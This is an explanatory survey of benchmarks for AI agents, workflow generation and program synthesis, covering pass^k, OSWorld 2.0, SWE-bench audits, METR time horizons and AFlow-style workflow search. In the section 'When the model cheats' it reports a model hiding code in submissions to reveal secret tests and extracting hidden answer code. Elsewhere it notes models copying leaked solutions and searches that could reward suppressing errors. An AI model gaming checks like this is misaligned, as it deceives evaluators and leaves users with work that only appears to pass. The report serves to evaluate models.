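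If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 trials, its pass^1 is 75%. Of the 70 possible groups of four trials, 15 contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%. Raising 75% to the fourth power gives about 32%, but that method overestimates pass^4 on average, because random error in a measured rate inflates the average of its fourth power.

Programming benchmarks often use the similar-looking pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same eight trials, pass@4 is 100%, since any four of them include at least two successes. Pass@k is a reasonable measure when a checker can pick out a successful attempt. In customer service, where every attempt affects a customer, pass^k is more relevant.

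Two agents with the same average success rate can also differ greatly on pass^k. An agent that always solves the same three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^4 of 75%, while an agent with a 75% chance of solving each task has a pass^4 of 32%. The consistent agent is much easier to build into a workflow, because a team can learn which tasks to send to a person.

τ-bench itself puts an agent in the role of a customer-service worker for a shop or an airline. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow a written policy while it uses tools to change bookings or orders. At the end, a program compares the database with the state it ought to be in. In 2024, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 in the shop was below 25%. Those scores say little about current models. A successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the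 customer has tools too, as *MUA-RL* (2025) describes, so the agent may have to talk her through changing a setting on her own phone. *On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) relays two criticisms of the original: it covers few kinds of business, and simulated customers may be more predictable than real ones.

### Large sets of tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models, makes it easy to connect many tools. Anthropic describes a setup with 58 tools whose descriptions take up about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything. The most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and filling in the wrong inputs, especially when tools have similar names.

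On Anthropic's internal MCP tests with large sets of tools, Claude Opus 4 improved from 49% to 74% when it could search for tools instead of receiving every description at once. The newer Opus 4.5 improved from 79.5% to 88.1%. In another internal test, adding sample calls to the descriptions raised accuracy on complicated inputs from 72% to 90%. So part of a model's apparent failure to use tools comes from how developers present them. *OSWorld-MCP Benchmark Leaderboard* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) presents a public test for agents that can both call MCP tools and operate a screen.

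### Full completion and partial credit

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is one of the more realistic tests of long jobs. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a guide, finding receipts in an email account, matching them to bank charges and looking up employee details in an old report. A new email can arrive halfway through and change what the claim should contain.

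After each run, the graders check the computer's final state against the task's checkpoints, which average 27 per task. Full completion means every checkpoint passes, and partial credit gives a share of the points for the checkpoints that pass. The table shows the best June 2026 results for three models, followed by later results listed by Steel.dev.

| Agent | Full completion | Partial credit | Conditions |
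| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | June release, about $72 per task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | June release, about $34 per task |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | June release, about $26 per task |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | August release, modified tasks and grading |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | About $16 per task |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | Offline part of the August release |

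The companies reported the later scores themselves, and Simular also helped create the benchmark. According to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), the official list did not change between 25 June and early September. Agents have probably improved a good deal since June, but the changes to the tasks and grading make it hard to say by how much.

Partial credit can be misleading. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on it than Opus 4.7 but completed fewer tasks. An agent that fills in the expense form correctly but misses the late email may earn most of the points for a claim that somebody has to withdraw. Full completion is a strict standard because errors accumulate. On a task with 27 independent checkpoints, an agent must pass each one 97.5% of the time to complete the task half the time. But full completion is closer to what users need, because a user with a partly finished job first has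 to find out which part is wrong.

The June agents rarely failed at clicking or coding. They forgot instructions, overlooked information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped the final check. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, but no agent in the comparison completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

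### Workflows from a description

All these agents do a job once and leave no reusable procedure behind. *Chat2Workflow* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can write such a procedure. It used Dify and Coze, two platforms on which businesses build workflows by connecting boxes, or nodes, with arrows. A node might call a language model, run code, choose between branches or search the web.

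Three computer-science students wrote 27 tasks based on real workflows, with 79 instructions in total. In one task, the user wants a workflow that reads a person's description of what they hope to learn and produces a study plan. In the next instruction, the user wants the workflow changed so that it writes a syllabus and then generates a full tutorial, chapter by chapter.

The model receives the instruction, the earlier conversation and a guide to 20 node types. It returns a list of the nodes it has chosen, an explanation of its design and the workflow in a structured text format. Software converts the workflow into a file the platform can run.

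The *pass rate* is the share of instructions for which the workflow is valid. The answer must have the right format, convert and import without errors, and use the input and output names the user specified. A language model then checks that the workflow agrees with the explanation and contains the nodes the job requires.

The *resolve rate* measures whether the workflow works. The researchers run the workflow on three test cases for each instruction. A run fails if it crashes, returns nothing or produces the wrong type of file. GPT-5.1 then compares any text in the output with the request and with a reference answer, if there is one. Under the published procedure, a workflow that outputs only a file succeeds if the file type is right, so a report full of errors could count as a success.

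These are the results for five of the 15 models, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Pass rate | Resolve rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80.2% | 60.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.3% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.5% | 47.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 69.2% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 13.9% | 6.6% |

Every model's resolve rate was lower than its pass rate, and models that produced more valid workflows didn't always produce more working ones. On tasks for software developers, GLM-4.6 had a higher pass rate than its successor GLM-4.7 (46% against 42%), but its workflows resolved only 6% of the test cases, compared with 19% for GLM-4.7. Some errors were simple, such as unclosed brackets. Others were structural. For the tutorial task, Kimi-K2-Instruct drew an arrow from a loop to the starting node inside it, so the workflow couldn't run. All these models have newer successors, which may do considerably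 better.

When the requirements changed, most models did worse on both measures with each round, although the decline slowed. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model that has understood the core of a job handles later changes better. But some tasks have only two rounds, so the third-round scores come from a different set of tasks. They give this as the reason GPT-5.2 seemed to improve in the third round, and it could also explain some of the slowing in other models. Later rounds also have more requirements, because the test cases still cover the earlier instructions. Researchers could measure the difficulty of revision alone by giving a model all the final requirements at once and comparing the result with the workflow it reached by revision.

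Zhong and colleagues also built a system that gives the model written guidelines, reminds it of the variables in earlier versions, allows five attempts and automatically repairs four common errors. The system raised the resolve rate by 4.8 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 6.1 for GPT-5.2. The gain is fairly small for so much help, probably because the repairs mostly fix a workflow's form, and it can still do the wrong thing afterwards.

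An exact specification makes a workflow easier to build, but AI systems still sometimes fail. In *Beyond Generalist LLMs*, Borman, Wandabwa and colleagues (2026) gave coding systems diagrams specifying every step and branch of ten business processes, and had them build agents to carry out the processes. The researchers needed 371 attempts to get 300 working agents. The smallest diagram, with nine nodes, had the highest failure rate (46%), so size was a poor guide to difficulty. The researchers also designed a system for this one job, in which the model fills in parts of a fixed template. It failed outright as often as the general coding assistant Cline, but the agents it did produce chose tools more accurately than those from the two general assistants tested, and it used over 95% fewer tokens to build them. The researchers wrote all ten processes themselves, and none required judgement about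 an ambiguous case.

### Unclear goals, changing tools and costly mistakes

People often don't know exactly what they want from a workflow until they see one. But the *Chat2Workflow* volunteers kept an instruction only if another person could rebuild the core of the intended workflow from it without ambiguity, which would have ruled out a request like "Tell me whether iron would help." In *OSWorld 2.0*, only 6 of the 108 tasks require the agent to ask a simulated user for missing information.

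Test designers also keep the tools fixed so that scores from different months are easier to compare. Zhong and colleagues used a single version of Dify and removed cases whose sources change over time. XLANG Lab runs its own copies of websites so that their layouts stay the same. In ten of its tasks, a message changes the job while the agent is working, but the buttons stay where they were. These tests therefore don't show whether a workflow would still work after a website it depends on is redesigned.

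Most scores also treat all failures alike. Suppose one workflow stops on 5% of invoices and leaves them for a clerk, at a cost of $5 each, while another pays the wrong supplier on 2%, at a cost of $200 each. Over 1,000 invoices, the first workflow's failures cost $250 and the second's cost $4,000, although the second has the higher success rate.

XLANG Lab ran separate checks for harmful side effects on some of its tasks. One agent uploaded a software project as instructed and published a secret access key along with it. Another found that the computer had about 398 MB of disk space left, then downloaded 372 MB of audio and filled the disk.

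## Benchmarks on writing programs

Researchers have studied program synthesis for much longer than they have studied workflow generators. Every method below needs a source of candidate programs and a way to choose among them. The sources have improved greatly since 2011, but choosing among the programs still depends on examples, tests or a scoring program that a person has to supply.

### Searching a small language

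FlashFill, a feature that Microsoft added to Excel in 2013, writes small text-editing programs from examples. Sumit Gulwani, a Microsoft researcher, published the method in 2011. If a user types "M. Lopez" next to "Maria Lopez" in a column of full names, FlashFill looks for a program that turns the full name into the shortened one and uses it to fill in the remaining rows.

The search is feasible because the programs come from a very small language. They can copy part of the input, insert fixed text, join pieces together and use simple conditions and loops. A great many programs still fit a single example. The "M" could be the first letter of the input, the first capital letter or a fixed M. FlashFill represents all the combinations compactly by storing the alternatives for each piece of the output instead of listing every complete program. When the user adds "J. Chan" for "John Chan", it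 keeps only the programs that fit both examples, which rules out the fixed M. It then picks one of the remaining programs using a ranking that favours simple, general ones.

The chosen program always fits the examples, but it may not do what the user wants. "Take the last word" and "take the second word" both fit the two names above, but they give different results for "Mary Ann Evans". If FlashFill chooses the second-word program, the user has to notice "M. Ann" further down the column and correct it. FlashFill also can't write a script that logs in to a laboratory's website, because its language has no instruction for that.

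### Sampling programs and testing them

Language models can write programs without being restricted to a small language, but they don't guarantee that the programs are correct. OpenAI's Codex (2021), a language model with further training on public code, wrote Python functions from descriptions in words. To measure how often the functions worked, OpenAI's researchers wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems with tests. Codex solved 28.8% of them at the first attempt, while GPT-3, a general model without the extra training, solved none. Current models solve nearly all of them.

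Codex did much better with more attempts. The researchers measured this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes the tests. They drew n programs for a problem, counted the c that passed, and estimated pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of groups of k programs in which none passes. If two of ten programs pass, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

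Someone who received three of those programs and picked one at random would still have only a 20% chance of a working program. The extra programs help only if she has tests to identify one that works. A version of Codex with additional training on standalone functions solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt, and for 77.5% it produced at least one correct program in 100 attempts. When the researchers chose the program to which the model gave the highest average probability, without running the tests, the choice was right for 44.5% of problems, so most of the gain from 100 attempts required the tests.

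AlphaCode, which DeepMind presented in 2022, applied the same idea to programming competitions on a much larger scale. Competitors there read a long problem statement with a few sample inputs and outputs, and hidden tests judge what they submit. AlphaCode worked in four steps:

1. A language model wrote up to a million programs for a problem.
2. Software ran them on the sample inputs and discarded about 99%, which gave wrong answers.
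3. A second model invented new inputs, and software grouped the surviving programs by their outputs on these. Nobody knew the correct outputs, but programs that always agreed probably used the same approach.
4. AlphaCode submitted one program from each of the largest groups, up to ten in total.

In simulated entries to ten programming contests, AlphaCode ranked on average at about the middle of the field. That result is now dated, but many later systems also generate large numbers of candidate programs and filter them.

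### Evolving programs against a score

If a test gives programs a numerical score instead of only accepting or rejecting them, a system can identify which failed attempts are closer to success and build on those. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, did this for mathematical problems. One was to find the largest set of points, in a grid with three positions along each dimension, with no three on a line.

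People wrote most of the program, which went through the points in order of priority and added each one to the set unless it completed a line. The language model wrote only the function that assigned the priorities, and each function's score was the size of the set it produced. In each round, FunSearch gave the model high-scoring earlier functions and prompted it for a better one. Software ran the new function, discarded it if it crashed or took too long, and otherwise stored it with its score. FunSearch kept several separate populations of functions so that one early success would not crowd out every other approach. In eight dimensions, it found a set of 512 points; the previous record was 496.

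AlphaEvolve (2025), also from Google DeepMind, extended the method from one short function to whole files of code. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the standard recursive method from 1969 needs 49. It also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres. Google reports that the rule recovers 0.7% of its worldwide computing capacity on average.

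The scheduling rule is more like a workflow than a record-breaking set of points is, because it has to work on jobs that arrive after someone has approved it. Google could test candidate rules on a simulator of its data centres, using records of past workloads, but few offices have a simulator of their own work.

### From functions to whole projects

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, moved testing from single functions to real software projects. Each problem comes from a bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report or request and the project's code from before the fix, and must write a patch (a set of changes to the code). Two groups of hidden tests then check the patch. The first group fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The second group already passes and should still pass if the patch hasn't broken anything else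 those tests cover.

The best model in the original SWE-bench experiments solved about 2% of the problems. Some problems were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the top score on this set was 80.9%, but it had risen only six percentage points in the previous six months.

To find out why progress had slowed, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of them had serious faults. One problem's tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. Another problem's tests cover three bugs, though its description covers only one. The faulty problems number about 82, or 16% of the whole set. A model that failed all of these and solved every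 other problem would score about 84%, so the leading models had little room left to improve.

Some models could pass faulty problems because they had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled a parameter from the software's release notes that the tests required but the problem description didn't mention. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced another problem's description and fix when given only the problem's ID number.

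OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had introduced it as a harder, more varied test with code that models had not yet seen. The top score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this set too. Five engineers reviewed each of the 286 problems flagged by an automatic filter and judged 249 to be broken, while a parallel review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and withdraws the recommendation.

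If that estimate is right, a model that solved only the sound problems could score at most 70%, so the top score of 80.3% must include passes on at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these passes may come from tests that are too weak to catch an incomplete fix, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's problems. The real share with weak tests could be higher, because the audit looked closely only at flagged problems, and problems that models pass raise less suspicion. Copying could also explain some of the passes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

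There is no simple way to correct the scores, because overly strict tests lower them by rejecting good programs, while weak tests and leaked answers raise them by letting bad or copied programs pass.

### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

Even fair tests check only part of what a project needs from a patch. METR (2026) asked four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 AI-written patches as they would in their normal work. The patches covered 95 problems from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects and came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers which patches a person had written.

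The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR divided each model's approval rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests, compared with 35 points before it. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

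Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem, and others broke code elsewhere. Many had poor code quality, meaning they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. A user who needs a result today may not care, but poor quality makes a stored workflow harder for the next person to change.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the models. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise a patch after review. METR also expects that better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the standard easier to meet. The human fixes changed only about 17 lines on average, so the experiment provides little evidence about large programs. Newer models may also do better. METR found some evidence that the maintainers' scores were rising more slowly than the test scores, but the difference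 was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best available when released.

### METR's time horizon

METR also measures how long a task can be before an agent is likely to fail. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. This time indicates how difficult the tasks are, and the agent usually finishes them much faster than a person.

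METR hires skilled programmers to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve equivalent to P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where P is the agent's chance of success and t is the time a human takes. The 50% horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent's chance of success is one half, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

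An agent with a two-hour horizon may consistently succeed on some two-hour tasks and consistently fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the task, and someone who already knows the project would often be faster.

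In 2025, o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By early 2026, the leading models had reached the limit of the test. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours, and it warns that measurements above that are unreliable with these tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

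The 50% standard is also low for a procedure that people depend on, an objection Marcus makes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success as four hours. If its 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, b in the formula would be 1, and the horizon at 99% success would be about ten minutes. METR has not measured the 99% horizon and says it would need many more short tasks to do so. Still, the calculation shows how misleading it would be to say the model can do two days' work without giving the success rate.

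### When the model cheats

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, produced three very different horizons from the same runs. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

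| How METR counts the cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The choice has such a large effect because there are few long tasks, and leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative ones. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate what the model could do without cheating, but counting it as success measures the wrong ability.

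A workflow generator that cheated in this way could leave the user with a stored program that works only on the test cases, which is the kind of result Ought warned about.

### Measurements on less tidy work

METR has started to include less tidy work in its tests. In January, METR (2026) noted that its suite had few tasks left that the newest models could not do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest evaluation on 20 November. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgement than on coding.

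Witkin's *Against the METR graph* had criticised the earlier tasks as unrealistic, citing limits that METR acknowledges: software has to be able to score every answer, no other agents are involved, and few tasks punish a single mistake. Results from real work suggest these limits matter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. It also varied greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

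From the same kind of data, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Mythos Preview's four hours on METR's tasks is 15 times the OpenAI figure. Part of that gap comes from whose time is measured, since a company's own researchers can be several times faster than METR's newcomers. Real requests are also vaguer than METR's tasks. Even so, OpenAI's figures show rapid progress.

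The analysis group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

### From a passing program to a dependable procedure

If a model writes a correct program only half the time but a good checker rejects the failures, a user can keep a correct program and run it for years. Marcus's objection to the 50% standard is therefore stronger for an agent that redoes the job each time than for a workflow generator with a good checker. Retrying does not always help, however, since GPT-5 failed consistently on a third of tasks.

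Without the checker, the same user has a program that is wrong half the time and no way to tell. Benchmarks that score answers automatically use tests prepared beforehand, and professional engineers still got many of those tests wrong. A clinic that asks for a script to file test results has no hidden test suite. It might try the script on ten patients and never find out how it handles two patients with the same name and date of birth.

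Like the tests of tool use, these benchmarks do not measure maintenance, which only tests of long-term upkeep cover. Both kinds also usually score an honest refusal the same as any other failure.

Models could help by writing the missing checks. They already write ordinary tests, and some can write formal proofs, which cover every input that the specification describes. Deciding what to check is harder. In METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's employees considered none of the evaluations useful. That is only one task, and a much harder one than writing tests for a filing script. But a model that misunderstands what the clinic wants is likely to build the same misunderstanding into both the script and its tests, so the script will pass them anyway.

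## Experiments that search for better workflows

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve improved programs by scoring many versions and building on the best. Researchers have applied the same method to workflows. A model writes a workflow, software runs it on questions with known answers, and the model uses the results to write the next version. No model's weights change during the search, so any improvement comes from changes to the workflow's code or its prompts, the written instructions for each model call.

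### An archive of agents

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, had a "meta agent" write new agents as Python code. They use "agent" broadly, so many of these programs are workflows with a fixed order of steps. The search works as follows:

1. The archive starts with known designs, such as taking a vote among several answers or having a model criticise and refine its own answer.
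2. The meta agent reads the archive, describes a new idea in words and writes it as code. It then revises the design twice to make sure it is new.
3. Software runs the program on a set of validation questions. If the program crashes, the meta agent has up to five chances to repair it.
4. The program and its score go into the archive, and the cycle repeats.

The researchers supply fewer than 100 lines of basic functions, and the meta agent writes one function that takes a task and returns an answer. That function can contain any code, so the search could in theory find any workflow, though in practice it is limited to those a model can generate in a few dozen attempts.

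Low-scoring designs stay in the archive because they may contain useful ideas. In one experiment, the task was to work out the rule that turns one small coloured grid into another. GPT-4 wrote 25 designs, the older GPT-3.5 carried out their steps, and each design was scored on 20 puzzles. The fifth, eleventh and twelfth designs introduced varied feedback, reviewers for particular traits such as simplicity, and simulated human comments. None scored especially well at first, but the best design combined all three ideas. On other benchmarks, designs found by the search outscored human-made ones by 13.6 points out of 100 in reading comprehension and 14.4% in mathematics.

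*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design (2025)* calls this loop "sample-evaluate-iterate" and lists other systems that use it.

### AFlow's tree of workflows

A longer record of past attempts is harder for a model to use, so *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) organises the record as a tree. It adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to decide which moves to explore further. Each point in the tree is a complete workflow, and each branch is an edit that turns one workflow into another. The search can change the prompts and the code that connects the operators, but not the underlying model.

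Before the search, AFlow sets aside 80% of the questions for a final test. It runs a blank workflow five times on the other 20% and keeps the questions whose scores vary most. This saves money, because a question that every workflow answers correctly can't show which workflow is better. But this selection can also remove questions that the blank workflow always gets wrong, including some that a better workflow might solve.

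Each round starts by choosing a workflow to edit. Candidate i has the probability

P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) · exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max)),

where n is the number of candidates, sᵢ is the candidate's score and s_max is the best score. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 0.2 and α to 0.4. The first term gives every candidate some chance, and the second favours high scores. The blank workflow always remains a candidate, so the search can start again from nothing if it gets stuck.

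### One round on the iron review

Suppose an expert has written 40 questions about supplements, with answers, and the search has three candidates. Using invented scores, a blank workflow with one model call gets 40%, the eleven-line review program gets 60%, and a version that also revises its summary gets 62%. With scores in percentage points, the formula gives them chances of 7%, 31% and 62%.

- **Select.** The draw picks the eleven-line program.
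- **Modify.** A model called the optimiser reads the program, the results of earlier edits to it and a log of wrong answers. The log shows that `screen` accepts some trials on one run and rejects them on the next. The optimiser replaces the single verdict with a majority of three.
- **Run.** Software runs the new program on all 40 questions, five times each. It averages 67%.
- **Record.** AFlow notes beside the eleven-line program that this edit raised the score from 60% to 67%, and adds the new program to the tree. If a later round returns to the eleven-line program, the optimiser will see the note.

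If the first search for each question returns 20 studies, the old program makes 22 model calls and the new one makes 62. This one round therefore takes 40 × 5 × 62 = 12,400 calls.

The gain of seven points is about three questions out of 40, so it could be luck. Choosing the best of many workflows makes luck a bigger problem. If 20 workflows each had a true success rate of 60% and made independent errors, the highest score among them on one pass through 40 questions would still average about 74%. AFlow therefore needs the separate test questions.

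### Searching over wording

A developer who already has a sensible workflow can keep its structure and search only for better prompts. With *DSPy* (2023), the developer writes the program and describes each step's inputs and outputs, and a "compiler" generates and tests prompts for the steps.

*GEPA* (2025) gives a model records of complete runs, including tool calls and their results. The model describes in words what went wrong and proposes new prompts. GEPA keeps prompts with different strengths and combines the lessons in them, instead of building only on the prompt with the highest average score. It beat MIPROv2, the leading prompt optimiser at the time, by more than 10%. In one comparison plotted in the paper, it also scored well above reinforcement learning with 24,000 runs, which, unlike GEPA, changes the model's weights.

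### What a search gains and costs

Zhang and colleagues tested AFlow on six sets of reading, coding and mathematics problems. They report an average gain of 5.7% over workflows by human designers and 19.5% over earlier automatic methods. On some tasks, a smaller model with an AFlow workflow beat GPT-4o at 4.55% of the running cost. That figure excludes the cost of the search.

*BayesFlow* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carrying out the steps. The model's average score over six benchmarks was 68.0% when it was told to reason step by step, 73.1% with Hu and colleagues' search, 76.2% with AFlow and 80.8% with the paper's own method. That method builds a workflow one step at a time, and before keeping a step it tests several complete workflows that begin with the steps so far and the new one.

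AFlow's gains over step-by-step reasoning varied widely. It added 1.3 points on school mathematics, where the model already scored 95.2%, and 16.9 points on harder mathematics. On one reading benchmark, it occasionally failed to produce an effective workflow.

A search can also reward a workflow for hiding its errors. When a workflow crashed, Yuan and colleagues asked the model to repair it but banned "try-except" blocks, which let a program catch an error and keep running. Without the ban, the model could have suppressed the error message without fixing the fault.

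The cost of a search depends mostly on how many candidate workflows it tests and how many questions it tests them on. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports that one 20-round AFlow search cost about $44. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, an AFlow search used 39 to 114 million input tokens. A $44 search adds less than half a cent to the cost of each run if the finished workflow is run 10,000 times, but 88 cents if it is run 50 times.

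A new task usually requires a new search, because the scores that guided the old one came from a different set of questions. *HierFlow* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that workflows from such searches often fail on unfamiliar kinds of task. Adding new operators, or possible steps, also requires a new search, because the old one did not include them. For example, Hao and colleagues added tool calls to the possible steps, and their system uses records of past tasks to search for a good arrangement.

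Li and colleagues search for a workflow separately for each question instead of in advance. But a new question has no answer key, so a language model has to score the candidates. Training a model to write a suitable workflow in one pass avoids repeated searches.

### One agent playing every part

Many of these workflows send every step to the same model with different instructions, such as "solve this" and "review the solution". *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) tested whether the separate agents matter by having one agent run the whole workflow in a single conversation, following each role's instructions in turn. The workflows came from AFlow and the paper's own search method, OneFlow, in which one model proposes improvements and a second tries to make them cheaper.

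GPT-4o mini carried out the steps. These are average scores and total running costs over six benchmarks:

| Method | Average score | Running cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One plain request | 72.9% | – |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 75.3% | – |
| AFlow, separate agents | 78.9% | $6.28 |
| AFlow, one agent | 77.7% | $4.09 |
| OneFlow, separate agents | 79.0% | $2.14 |
| OneFlow, one agent | 79.4% | $1.71 |

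The one-agent costs are estimates that assume ideal reuse of text the model has already processed. The larger saving came from OneFlow's simpler workflows, which cost about a third as much as AFlow's even when run with separate agents.

The result suggests that a workflow's steps and instructions matter more than its division into agents. It isn't evidence against searching, because the single agent still followed a workflow that a search had found. In a single conversation, later steps are also exposed to earlier mistakes, which may be why AFlow's score on questions about several Wikipedia articles fell from 72.1% to 68.4%.

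A single agent can't imitate a workflow that combines different models. In a small test, AFlow designed workflows that mixed GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku, but these rarely beat the best workflow that used only one of them. The test covered only this pair of older models, and better combinations may exist.

### Six multi-agent designs against one agent

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang et al., 2026) compared six multi-agent designs with a single agent on 3,302 problems from ten benchmarks. Every design used GPT-4.1 and had access to the same tools. Five of the multi-agent designs were created by people and stay fixed, while the sixth, EvoAgent, changes its agents' prompts through evolutionary search. The table gives averages over three runs, with three of the ten benchmarks shown separately.

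| Design | All problems | Tokens per problem | Competition mathematics | Writing functions | Following exact instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 76.7% | 23,700 | 48.9% | 85.0% | 63.1% |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 30,000 | 36.7% | 81.2% | 65.6% |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 103,000 | 4.4% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 33,000 | 27.8% | 94.7% | 53.2% |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 8,700 | 25.6% | 88.8% | 43.0% |
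| CAMEL | 68.6% | 7,700 | 26.7% | 88.0% | 60.4% |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 11,600 | 17.8% | 61.1% | 67.6% |

Only EvoAgent beat the single agent overall, and its lead of 3.1 points would shrink to about 1.2 without one benchmark of varied reasoning puzzles. ChatEval used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent and scored lower overall, although it was far better at following exact instructions.

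Discussion can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Fu and colleagues examined 371 school mathematics problems on which ChatEval's first "expert" gave a clear number. The final answer was wrong on 36 problems that the first expert had answered correctly, and right on only 6 that it had answered incorrectly.

The ranking changed on GAIA, a set of research tasks that involve web searches and files. Jarvis, in which a controller plans the job and assigns the parts, scored 46.7% against the single agent's 37.6% and used fewer tokens. EvoAgent scored slightly below the single agent. Each design had only one run on GAIA, so small differences mean little.

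### 28,568 workflows on 26 puzzles

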